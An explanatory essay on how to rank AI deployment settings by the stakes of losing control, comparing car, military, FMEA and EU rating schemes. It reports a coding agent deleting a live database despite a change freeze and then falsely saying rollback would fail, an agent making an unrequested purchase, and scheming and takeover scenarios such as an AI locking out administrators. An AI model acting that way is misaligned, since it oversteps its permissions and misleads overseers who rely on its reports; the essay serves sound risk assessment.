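# Criteria for ranking AI deployment settings by the stakes of losing control

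## Deployment settings and what losing control means

An AI deployment setting consists of what an AI system is used for, the environment it works in, and the access and permissions it has there. A mistake that wastes an hour when a model summarises letters may kill people when the same model operates electrical switches. Anyone who decides where to allow AI systems, and with what safeguards, therefore has reason to compare settings by their stakes, meaning the harm to expect if people lose control of the system there. This comparison requires criteria and a clear definition of "losing control", but experts disagree about what the term means.

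Most of the concern about losing control is about AI agents. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that performs complex tasks adaptively, uses tools and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. In practice, an agent is usually a language model inside a software loop. The software gives the model a goal, then runs each command the model produces and returns the result until the task ends. An agent that can run code, send email or move money may act before anyone has read what it wrote, whereas a chatbot that only writes text leaves every action to its reader.

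### What it means to control an AI agent

Bengio and colleagues describe control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticise most writing on the subject for discussing loss of control without first establishing what control is. They define people as being in control when they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention.

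If an agent pays a company's invoices, its supervisor has to see the payments, recognise a wrong one, and be able to block or recall it. If the log arrives a day late, the supervisor cannot tell a real invoice from a forged one, or the bank will not reverse the transfer, the loop fails, however well its other parts work. Chin and colleagues add that the supervisor needs enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbances arise ("requisite variety" in cybernetics), and that the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

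On this account, control depends on who holds it and at what level. For example, a company that cannot recall one payment may still be in full control of its finances. Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. Systems far below superintelligence, they add, can cause such a loss. Under so broad a definition, loss of control has existed for a very long time, so the definition alone is not enough to identify the settings that deserve alarm.

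Safety engineers reach a similar view. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI*, apply a method from safety-critical industries that models an organisation and its machines as control structures. On this view, control is lost when the whole system operates outside the limits that keep it safe, which can happen even when each AI component works as its developers trained it. Their analysis also separates settings where people supervise an AI system from settings where the AI system is the controller and makes decisions from its own observations. Anyone rating a setting should find out early which arrangement is in place, because people can do much less at the moment of failure when the AI system is the controller.

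### Two definitions and a deleted database

Two definitions of loss of control have particular weight in policy because broad groups of experts and officials worked on both. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily use to comply with part of the EU AI Act, describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text). The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report used the term for cases where one or more AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and there is "no clear path to regaining control".

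The 2026 edition describes loss of control in two ways. Its glossary keeps the phrase about a clear path, while in the chapter on the subject Bengio and colleagues write of cases where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The newer wording makes clear that a system counts even if people could still regain control of it at extreme cost, which the older wording left in doubt. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its taxonomy of incidents on this division between costly recovery and no recovery.

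Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, applied the Code's definition and the Report's 2025 definition to an accident from the summer of 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out an AI coding agent from the company Replit. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page has an entry dated 18 July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then generated a false statement that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan without touching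 code.

The Code's definition, read literally, covers this case because Lemkin had given a plain instruction and could not rely on the agent to follow it. The Report's definition excludes it because regaining control was quick and easy.

Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant loss of control to include accidents as small as the deleted database, for two reasons. First, they compared the concrete loss-of-control scenarios they found in the literature by severity and persistence, and none does as little damage. Second, the Code classes loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be capable of spreading at scale. The second reason is much stronger. Researchers who write scenarios choose disasters, so the lack of small accidents in their work reflects their interests and is little evidence of where a legal term stops. A recital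 of the Code also supports Stix and colleagues, because it tells signatories to interpret the list of risks in light of the probability and severity of harm where the list leaves doubt.

A strict definition also has drawbacks, though. Stix and colleagues concede that some small accidents may be early warnings of large ones, and that the moment when people lose control may be hard to identify beforehand. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date" and saw it as covering a very wide spectrum. Taken literally, it would include a chatbot that bypasses one of its own guardrails.

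Two related terms distinguish small events from large ones. A control failure is an event in which an AI system acts against its operators' intent, or on a serious error, and nobody stops it immediately. Loss of control is a state in which people cannot reliably direct, change or shut down the system, and it comes in degrees. The deletion was a control failure, and Lemkin's loss of control was slight and brief.

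People can also lose control without any dramatic event. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines oversight, from passive loss, in which people come to depend on AI so heavily that their oversight becomes meaningless. Their chapter deals with active loss. Ratings of deployment settings need to account for both, because a supervisor who approves everything gives little protection when a failure occurs.

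### What makes up a deployment setting

All three of Masad's remedies concerned the agent's surroundings: what it could reach, what it was allowed to do there, and how easily a user could undo the result. The same model would have done much less harm if it had been working on a copy of the database.

Stix and colleagues organise these surroundings under three headings. The "deployment context" is the combination of a use and the specific environment where it takes place. "Affordances" are the system's resources and opportunities for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or the means to open cloud computing accounts. "Permissions" are the actions it is authorised to take. A system needs both affordances and permissions to act. For example, it cannot post on a social media site unless it can reach the site and has authority to post. A description of a deployment setting therefore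 has to cover use, environment, affordances and permissions, and a change in any of them makes it a different setting.

The main example from Stix and colleagues shows why it makes little sense to rank whole sectors. One AI system scans and transcribes archival documents for a military, and another is part of the same military's targeting system. Both work in the same environment, but an error in the archive garbles an old document, while an error in targeting can kill people. Stix and colleagues hold that only the targeting system works in a high-stakes context. A ranking that puts "the military" above "finance" ignores differences this large within each sector, and it would place the archive system above an agent that trades with a bank's own money.

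The stakes also depend on what the system has permission to do. Suppose an administrator gives the archive system an account that can alter files across the ministry's network. The stakes rise even though the sector and the task are unchanged. Stix and colleagues therefore advise reassessing a deployment at set intervals and whenever its risk profile changes.

Their own proposals follow the example only partly, because they again list sectors. They suggest that policymakers treat critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development as high-stakes. The basis for this list is also thin. It rests on two concrete scenarios in the literature for infrastructure and two for the military, and it includes AI research mainly because companies and researchers are now focusing on it. The list is a reasonable guide to where an assessor should look first, but it cannot replace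 examining the particular use.

Bengio and colleagues single out three factors in the environment that bear on loss of control:

- Criticality is the importance of the systems or processes that the AI system interacts with, such as energy grids, financial systems or cloud platforms.
- Access is the set of resources and channels through which it can affect the world, including internet connections, computing infrastructure and conversations with users.
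- Permissions are its authorisations to take specific actions, for example to run code, start a payment or open an account.

The Report notes that an AI system with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks, such as creating new computing resources or copying its own model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another machine. The Report's account closely resembles Apollo Research's three headings, but this is weak independent support because Charlotte Stix also belonged to the Report's writing group.

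### Stakes, risk and the causes of failure

Criticality, access and permissions affect how bad a failure would be. Access and permissions also affect how likely one is, and a ranking by stakes has to keep the two questions apart. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. In the simplest form:

risk = probability of a control failure × expected harm if control fails

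The second factor is the stakes. If an agent in one setting fails once in a hundred years and does €10 million of damage, while an agent in another fails every year and does €100,000 of damage, each costs €100,000 a year on average. The risk is equal, but the stakes differ a hundredfold. Stix and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that malfunctions are not necessarily more frequent in high-stakes contexts, but their consequences are likely to be worse.

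It is practical to rate the stakes first because the probability of failure depends heavily on the model and its safeguards, and it can change with every new release. What a targeting system can do to people changes far more slowly. Experts also disagree about the probability of losing control in the severe sense. Bengio and colleagues report that some think it implausible and others think it likely enough to merit attention.

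The stakes should include one kind of probability, the chance that a failure continues once it has begun. If staff catch 95 of every 100 failures within minutes, at a cost of €10,000 each, and the other five do €2 million of damage each, the expected harm per failure is €109,500. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the five. An assessor who looked only at the typical failure would put the stakes at €10,000, less than a tenth of the expected harm.

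The stakes cover failures from any cause. Stix and colleagues call all such failures "malfunction" and divide them into misalignment and what they call pure malfunction. A misaligned system has goals, and therefore behaviour, that depart from what people intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent was competent but had learned the wrong goal. A pure malfunction is an error that doesn't come from a wrong goal. For example, when some users asked the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 about an odd string of letters that was extremely rare in their training data, the models explained the word "distribute" instead.

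Stix and colleagues expect pure malfunctions to remain even if researchers solve misalignment, since people tend to discover such faults only when they occur. Attackers can also cause failures. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a website or database that an agent will read, and the agent carries them out against its user's wishes.

An assessor seldom needs to know which cause led to a failure. Lemkin could not tell whether the agent had made up its statement about the rollback or had no information about the recovery options, and the data was gone in either case. The agent said it "panicked", but that account is generated text and poor evidence about what happened inside the model. The cause does affect the stakes in one respect, because a misaligned system's output may conceal what the system has done and so give people less chance to catch the failure early.

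### Five criteria

Stix and colleagues give two signs of a high-stakes context. People can reasonably expect a malfunction there to have severe effects, and features such as complexity and short response times make the malfunction more likely to cascade. They do not say how to measure either sign, and they list as an open research question which metrics and parameters should be used to classify a deployment context as high-stakes. Five criteria divide that question into parts that an assessor can examine separately.

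- Severity and reversibility concern how many people a failure harms and how badly, and how far anyone can restore the earlier state and at what cost.
- Speed concerns whether harm becomes serious before people have had time to notice the failure, decide what to do and act.
- Adversarial pressure is the effort that opponents put into causing a failure, exploiting it or prolonging it.
- Breadth and correlation concern how many deployments there are and whether a shared model or update could make them fail together.
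- The chance of timely correction is the likelihood that somebody notices the failure and puts it right before the harm becomes serious.

Each criterion has a rough counterpart in the EU Code. The Code lists significant impact, reach, high velocity and difficulty of reversal among the characteristics of systemic risks, and the level of human oversight and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the sources of those risks. But the Code is written for model providers, and its lists are meant for deciding which of a model's risks count as systemic. The lists come with no scale, and the Code's safety chapter applies to models, leaving the systems built on them to other rules.

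## How existing rating schemes turn criteria into a class

To rank settings by these criteria, an assessor needs a rule that converts the ratings into a class. Engineers who build cars, weapons and factory equipment have used such rules for decades, and EU law has looser ones for AI. The class normally determines how much testing and evidence a system needs before anyone may use it. An assessor who borrows a scheme should check whether the chance of failure affects the class, because a class that includes it measures risk rather than stakes.

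### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers give three ratings to each hazardous event, which combines a malfunction with a driving situation, such as a loss of braking at speed on a motorway.

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (death, or injuries that the victim may well not survive). Damage to property does not count.
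- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how much of the time the vehicle is in the situation. E4 means more than about 10% of operating time, E3 means 1% to 10%, E2 less than 1%, and E1 only rare occasions.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures whether the driver or other people on the road could still avoid the harm. At C1 at least 99% of them could, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than that.

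A table in the standard turns the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, or "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. The table is equivalent to adding the three ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A zero on any scale also means no ASIL applies.

This class sets the failure rate that engineers have to achieve, which for ASIL D is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation. Engineers assign the class without estimating how often the brakes will fail, so an ASIL is close to a measure of stakes. It includes exposure because a fault can occur at any moment, and exposure is the chance that the moment is a dangerous one.

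Two further rules matter for applying the scheme to AI. Engineers rate the event as though the system had no safety mechanisms of its own, although they may count independent ones outside it. They also ignore how many vehicles have the system.

### US military systems: severity and software control

The US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, *MIL-STD-882E*, dates from 2012. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists an amended text dated 27 September 2023 as current. A version F may follow. A 2024 briefing published by the NDIA, a US defence industry association, listed 62 gaps in the standard and described plans for the new version if the responsible bodies approved it. In May 2026 the Air Force was still using the 2023 text.

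The 2012 text has four severity categories, and one sufficient condition puts an accident in a category:

- Catastrophic: a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- Critical: permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
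- Marginal: an injury that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: anything smaller.

For most hazards, engineers combine the severity category with a probability level, which runs from Frequent down to Improbable (generally less than one in a million). A Catastrophic accident of Remote probability, for instance, is a Serious risk. This part of the standard therefore rates risk rather than stakes.

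The standard treats software differently because engineers cannot estimate its reliability as they can for hardware, according to a passage quoted by LDRA, a vendor of software testing tools. They therefore replace probability with a software control category, which describes how much authority the software has. In category 1 (autonomous), the software controls hardware that could cause an accident, and nothing outside the software can reliably detect a fault and step in. An NDIA briefing reproduces the definition, which also covers complex software with time-critical safety functions. In category 2 (semi-autonomous), independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. In category 3 (redundant fault tolerant), a person or another system has to complete each command, and there are independent back-ups. Software in category 4 (influential) only supplies information for decisions, and software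 in category 5 does not affect safety.

Crossing the category with the severity gives a software criticality index, where 1 is the most critical:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

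The index sets the "level of rigor", the minimum analysis and testing required. At index 1, engineers have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and run in-depth safety tests. At index 4, they only have to run safety tests. This half of the standard leaves out the probability of failure, so, like the ASIL, it comes close to rating stakes.

The same class can mean different things in different military organisations, because they may adapt the tables with formal approval. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local supplement for one of its test centres, treats every Serious software risk as High. A High rating at that centre therefore differs from a High rating elsewhere, which matters when comparing settings by their official labels. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) says the military standard defines few specific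 measures for each level of risk, and proposes that military developers use the car standard alongside it.

### One agent under both schemes

Suppose a regional electricity company lets an AI agent open and close switches on its network. The agent decides from sensor readings, its commands take effect in under a second, and nobody approves them individually. One failure to rate is the agent switching a line back on while a crew is repairing it.

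The car scheme gives the following steps:

1. Severity is S3, because a live high-voltage line can kill.
2. Exposure depends on how often crews are at work. If they are on some part of the network for a fifth of the hours in a year, that is above 10%, so E4.
3. Controllability is C3, because hardly anyone touching the line could get clear in time.
4. The sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so the event is ASIL D, the highest level.

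The military scheme has fewer steps. A death makes the severity Catastrophic. The agent's control category is 1 because it controls dangerous hardware and nobody can step in before the switch closes. For that severity and control category, the table gives a criticality index of 1, which is also the highest.

The two schemes give different results when the company adds protection. Suppose crews always put a physical lock on the switch and earth the line, connecting it to the ground so that the power cuts out at once if someone switches it on. The car scheme allows credit for these measures because they are independent of the agent. If they save the crew in at least 99% of cases, controllability improves to C1, the sum falls to 8, and the event drops two levels to ASIL B. Under the military scheme, the agent moves from category 1 to category 2, but the index for a Catastrophic accident is 1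 in both categories. The index moves to 2, a less critical level, only if a human dispatcher has to complete each command and independent back-ups are in place, and to 3 if the agent only gives advice.

The military table is the better guide to an AI system's authority because it distinguishes systems that control from systems that people supervise. But it puts an agent in category 3 if a dispatcher has to confirm each command, even if the dispatcher doesn't read them. An agent whose dispatcher confirms hundreds of commands a day without reading them is in category 1 in practice. The car scheme would account for this if the assessor rated how often the dispatcher stops a bad command.

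Both schemes also put very different levels of harm in their highest class. A switching agent that can kill a crew of two gets the highest class, and so would a targeting system that can kill several hundred people. This is acceptable for car engineers and weapons programmes because they use the class to decide how much care a product needs. It is a serious limit for a ranking of settings, because the settings of most interest would tie.

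The rigor tasks also pose a practical problem. At index 1 the military standard calls for analysis of the code, but the behaviour of an agent built on a language model comes mostly from its weights, which nobody can yet review as a programmer reviews source code.

### The car factors applied to a frontier AI company

In April 2026, a group of safety engineers and AI governance researchers applied the car factors to a leading AI model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), reviews a safety case that DeepMind published in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concluded that the model, when used inside the company, lacked the ability to cause severe harm by "scheming", meaning covertly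 pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

They wanted to know how strong the evidence had to be, which depends on how critical the deployment is. DeepMind had supplied no such analysis, so Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues made their own, factor by factor:

- Severity: DeepMind had not defined severe harm. The reviewers settled on more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident, and put the outcomes they had identified, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, at the highest level of any recognised scale.
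- Exposure: DeepMind had not specified what "internal" covered. It might mean the DeepMind division or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The reviewers judged exposure substantial in either case.
- Controllability: scheming is covert by definition, and human oversight suffers from alert fatigue and from reviewers' excessive trust in automated output. The reviewers called controllability uncertain.

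They concluded that the deployment was highly critical, and that a comparable profile in cars or aviation would trigger the strictest requirements. The safety case fell short of that standard, as they think most safety cases in the field would. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had meant it as research, and their demands apply only if DeepMind used it to decide.

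The high rating looks right, but it is not an ASIL, because the reviewers gave no numbers and changed the meaning of two of the factors. The car standard defines exposure as a share of operating time and explicitly excludes the number of vehicles, while the review uses it to mean breadth of deployment, or how many people and systems the model can reach. The change makes sense for software with billions of users, but it means the car table no longer applies. In that table, exposure alone can move an event with the highest ratings on the other two factors anywhere from A to D.

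The controllability rating follows largely from the choice of scheming as the failure. The same model could also bring down a service through an ordinary mistake, which engineers might notice within minutes. Car engineers rate each hazardous event separately, and an assessor of AI settings should do the same. Separate ratings matter here because Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues themselves argue that mundane unreliability could cause severe harm.

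The three factors leave out several of the reviewers' strongest concerns. Elsewhere in the review, the reviewers note that AI systems can act faster than employees and on a larger scale, and are more likely to fail together from a common cause. Many copies of one model, each with modest permissions, might together hold close to administrator rights over a whole network. The reviewers also judged how well people could recover from each kind of harm. They thought people could recover moderately well if staff caught a disabled safeguard early, but hardly at all after a compromise of critical infrastructure.

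### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a procedure that manufacturers use to find weak points in a product or process before customers do. A team lists each component or step, the ways it can fail, the effect and cause of each failure, and the checks already in place. The team then rates every failure from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity rates the effect, occurrence rates how often the cause is likely to arise, and detection rates how likely the existing checks are to catch the problem. The detection scale runs backwards, so 10 means that the checks would almost certainly miss it. In the traditional version the team multiplies the three:

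risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team works on the highest numbers first. For the electricity agent, a team might rate the live-line failure 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 7 for detection, for a product of 140. A frequent but harmless failure can score the same, which is one reason the car industry's 2019 handbook replaced the product with a table of action priorities.

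Among the engineering schemes, only FMEA rates detection on its own scale, so it is a natural source for the criterion of timely correction. The scale needs adapting, because detection normally refers to tests and inspections before the product leaves the factory, whereas the stakes of a deployment depend on whether somebody notices a failure while the system is running. The 2019 handbook includes a supplementary analysis for that purpose, which rates monitoring in operation. The occurrence scale also has to be dropped, because it rates probability, which a ranking by stakes leaves out.

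### The lists in EU law

The EU AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk and lists most of them in Annex III. Article 7 lets the European Commission add a use if it belongs to an area already in the annex, such as critical infrastructure, employment or law enforcement. The use must also pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

To judge the second condition, the Commission has to consider eleven criteria. Several also belong in a ranking by stakes: how widely people use the system, how far it acts autonomously and whether a person can override it, how intense the harm could be and how many people it could affect, and how easily anyone can correct or reverse the outcome. Others concern fairness, including whether the people affected can opt out and whether they are in a weak position relative to whoever uses the system. The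 Commission also weighs the likely benefits and any harm the system has already done, so it judges whether the risk is acceptable, and stakes are only part of that.

The Act gives its criteria no weights or thresholds, and the result is a yes or a no. Reversibility can hardly separate one candidate from another, because the Act treats adverse effects on health, safety or fundamental rights as never easily reversible, and those are the harms that qualify a use for the list. The Commission can add uses only within existing areas. None of these covers securities trading or AI research, so it cannot add an agent in either setting, however high the stakes are.

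The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law of 8 July 2026, kept the eleven criteria but changed when the class takes effect and, in part, what falls into it. It postponed the requirements for uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028.

The amending law also narrows what counts as a "safety component", which decides whether AI in areas such as electricity supply is high-risk. Systems that only improve performance, efficiency or convenience no longer count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. This exception is close to a test of stakes. Even if the electricity company described its switching agent as an efficiency tool, the agent would still count as a safety component because a failure can kill people.

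Article 2(3) of the Act, which the European Union did not amend, excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore gives no class to either of Apollo Research's military examples, the archive scanner and the targeting system.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, market impact and spread at scale are not enough to make a risk systemic, since it also has to arise from a model's most advanced capabilities. Six further characteristics add weight:

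- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than people can respond.
- It can cascade or compound with other risks.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A small number of actors or events can set it off.

This is the most complete of the lists, and it explicitly includes speed. It has no scale, but that hardly matters for loss of control, which every signatory has to assess anyway.

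### Apollo Research's two marks

Stix and colleagues have the shortest scheme, which uses only their two marks of a high-stakes setting: severe expected effects, and complexity with little time to respond. The second mark comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in the 1980s that accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave operators little slack. The switching agent has both marks and the archive scanner has neither. An agent that approves individual disability claims might have only the first, since a wrong refusal can ruin someone's life but the harm spreads slowly.

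The scheme has only two classes, but Stix and colleagues in effect recognise a third, above high-stakes. They would rule out some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. They also warn that a setting without the marks of a high-stakes one may still carry some risk, and advise assessing cascading failures there as well.

### Which criteria the schemes cover

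| Scheme | Severity and reversibility | Speed | Adversarial pressure | Breadth and correlation | Timely correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Injury only; no reversibility | Within controllability | No | No | Partly, through controllability |
| *MIL-STD-882E* | Yes; reversibility for environmental damage | Within the control category | No | Fleet size in the probability levels; no correlation | Partly, through the control category |
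| FMEA | Severity only | No | No | No | Yes, mainly before release |
| EU AI Act, Article 7(2) | Yes | No | No | Breadth only | Partly, through human override |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | As a source of risk | Reach and cascades; no correlation | As a source of risk |
| Stix and colleagues, two marks | Severity only | Yes | No | Cascades; no correlation | Partly, through time to respond |

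Five of the six schemes omit adversarial pressure, and the sixth, the Code, includes it only among the sources of risk. The omission is most surprising in the military standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, but it follows from how the standard defines a mishap. A mishap is an event that results in *unintentional* death, injury or damage, which excludes sabotage.

The gap can change a rating. If crews work on the electricity company's lines for only a few hours a year, exposure falls to E1 and the live-line failure drops from ASIL D to ASIL A. This is reasonable for a random fault, which would almost always occur when nobody is on the line. But an attacker who has taken over the agent can wait for those hours, so the rating for that case should go back to D. A misaligned agent that chose when to act would raise the same problem.

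None of the six schemes includes correlated failure, although some include breadth. The Code and the two marks include cascades, in which one failure causes the next, but correlated failures have a shared cause and can occur in systems that aren't connected. If 200 electricity companies ran the same agent and a faulty update reached all of them on one night, each deployment would be rated ASIL D with a criticality index of 1, the same as if only one company used the agent.

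Speed has the same problem to a lesser extent. Only the Code and the two marks name it. The car and military schemes treat it as part of whether people can intervene, so a reader can't tell from the final class whether a failure would be slow but unwatched or too fast for anyone to stop.

These are gaps in how the schemes assign a class, and engineers address some of them at other stages. Carmakers have a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, and ISO 26262 requires an analysis of common-cause failures after the ASIL is assigned. That analysis covers causes shared by parts of one vehicle, such as a common power supply, but a shared AI model can fail across a whole fleet.

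## How severe the harm could be and whether it can be undone

The car and military schemes both reach their top class at a single death, so a ranking of settings needs a severity scale that extends beyond that. It also needs a separate rating for reversibility, because two failures that do the same initial damage can leave people in very different situations a month later.

### A dollar scale for loss of control

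Stix and colleagues built a severity scale that runs from one dollar to human extinction. They searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies for passages that explained in causal detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, including the EU Code's and the 2025 Report's. They then dropped every scenario whose outcome was too vague to price, leaving 12.

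For half of their 12 scenarios, Stix and colleagues used a cost estimate from existing research on the same or a very similar disaster. For the others, they made rough calculations. In one scenario, AI systems that balance the electricity grid cause longer and longer blackouts and stop people from intervening. Stix and colleagues assumed that 5% to 15% of demand in the EU and the US would go unmet for three months, which is 82 to 246 million megawatt-hours, and valued each lost megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000. This gives a range of about $0.8 trillion to $3.7 trillion, and they used the average, $2.26 trillion.

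A logarithm then turns dollars into points from 0 to 100:

points = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The score is 100 times the base-10 logarithm of the loss in dollars, divided by 14.74. A loss of $1 scores 0, and a loss of $550 trillion, slightly more than the price put on human extinction, scores 100. Every tenfold increase in the loss adds 6.8 points. In another scenario, an AI system steals about $3 billion, which scores 64 (100 × 9.48 ÷ 14.74). The $31 that OpenAI's Operator agent paid for a dozen eggs in 2025, after a user had asked it only to find the cheapest ones, scores 10.

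| Scenario | Estimated loss | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 |
| Pandemic that kills 25% to 35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Decades of economic dislocation after people shut down a web of automated companies | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| Engineered pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| Security AI that locks administrators out of US infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
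| Military AI that escalates a clash between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| Blackouts in the EU and the US | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| Email assistant that slowly makes its users anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| Theft by hacking | $3 billion | 64 |

To divide the scale into classes, Stix and colleagues borrowed a threshold from the US Department of Homeland Security's *Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), which lists the kinds of disaster that the country should prepare for. The assessment counts a cyber attack on data as a national-level event if it costs at least $1 billion. With inflation that is about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. The threshold gives three classes:

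- Deviation covers events below the threshold, which do some harm and are easy to contain. None of the 12 scenarios belongs here.
- Bounded loss of control covers events that do great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight scenarios belong here.
- Strict loss of control covers harm that is maximal and permanent, such as extinction. Four scenarios belong here.

A logarithmic scale suits the evidence because the damage estimates are rough. For the security AI, Stix and colleagues took the damage that Hurricanes Sandy and Maria did to the places they hit and scaled it up to the whole United States. The results, $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion, differ twentyfold but score 82 and 91 on the scale. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for its least damaging scenario, $30 billion in a footnote and $3 billion in the appendix, but this changes the score by only 7 points and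 leaves the scenario in the same class.

The classes are much less useful for ranking than the points. Bounded loss of control covers harms from $1.4 billion to just short of extinction, a factor of nearly 400,000, so the theft shares a class with a pandemic that kills at least two billion people. Stix and colleagues expect later research to subdivide this class. No scenario falls between about $6 billion and $2 trillion, so an assessor will have no worked example to compare with a serious failure at a large bank or on a regional power grid, which would probably fall in that range.

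### One estimate on two axes

Stix and colleagues plot each scenario by severity and persistence on a graph. They define persistence as how difficult it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. But they use the same dollar figure for both axes, so every scenario has equal scores for severity and persistence, and the second axis adds no information.

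They acknowledge this in a footnote and call the two measures "quasi-equivalent" for these scenarios. They argue that longer events cost more, citing evidence from blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises. But that evidence compares events of the same kind, so it doesn't show that a costly event of one kind lasts longer than a less costly event of another. Often the opposite is true. A missile strike is over in a second, while a faulty benefits system may underpay people by a few dollars a month for a decade.

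The estimates also leave out duration in the scenarios where it matters most. In the email story it takes years for everyone to notice what the assistant is doing to them, but the $6.3 billion estimate covers one year. The scenario about automated companies describes decades of hardship, but its estimate is based on the first three years of the Great Depression. Both figures are conservative, as Stix and colleagues say, but nobody has yet measured how long the harm would last in any of the 12 scenarios. An assessor should rate duration directly, by asking how many hours, days or years it would take to halt the harm in a given setting.

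### What dollars leave out

The cost assigned to the clash between the US and China is the average of two published estimates, 1% and 10% of world output. Both estimates cover only the disruption to trade, so the figure leaves out the deaths and destroyed cities that a war between two nuclear powers could cause. Using it to compare a military setting with a financial one would badly understate the harm in the military setting.

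Where the scenarios do put a dollar value on deaths, the result depends on that value, which has nothing to do with AI. For extinction and for the worst pandemic, Stix and colleagues follow the legal scholar Richard Posner, who valued a life at $50,000. US transport regulators use more than $13 million. If a targeting system wrongly killed 200 people, the loss at Posner's value would be $10 million, which scores 47 and counts as a Deviation. At the regulators' value it would be $2.6 billion, which scores 64 and counts as Bounded loss of control.

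The Department of Homeland Security avoided this problem in the document that supplied the threshold. It refused to give deaths a dollar value, and for several kinds of event it counted one death as enough to qualify. A cyber attack on physical infrastructure, for instance, is a national-level event if it kills one person or costs $100 million. Stix and colleagues took the highest purely economic threshold in the list and applied it to everything. If hackers took over the electricity company's switching agent and killed a crew of two, the event would qualify under the original rules, but on the dollar scale, at Posner's price, it would score 34.

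The dollar value of harm also depends on how much the people affected own. Hurricane Maria cost Puerto Rico about $90 billion, which was 87% of the island's yearly output but 0.3% of yearly output for the United States as a whole. Some harm barely shows up in dollar figures. For the email assistant, Stix and colleagues assumed that one more American adult in a hundred would develop an anxiety disorder, and counted the average medical bill of $2,305 a year, which leaves out what it is like to be anxious.

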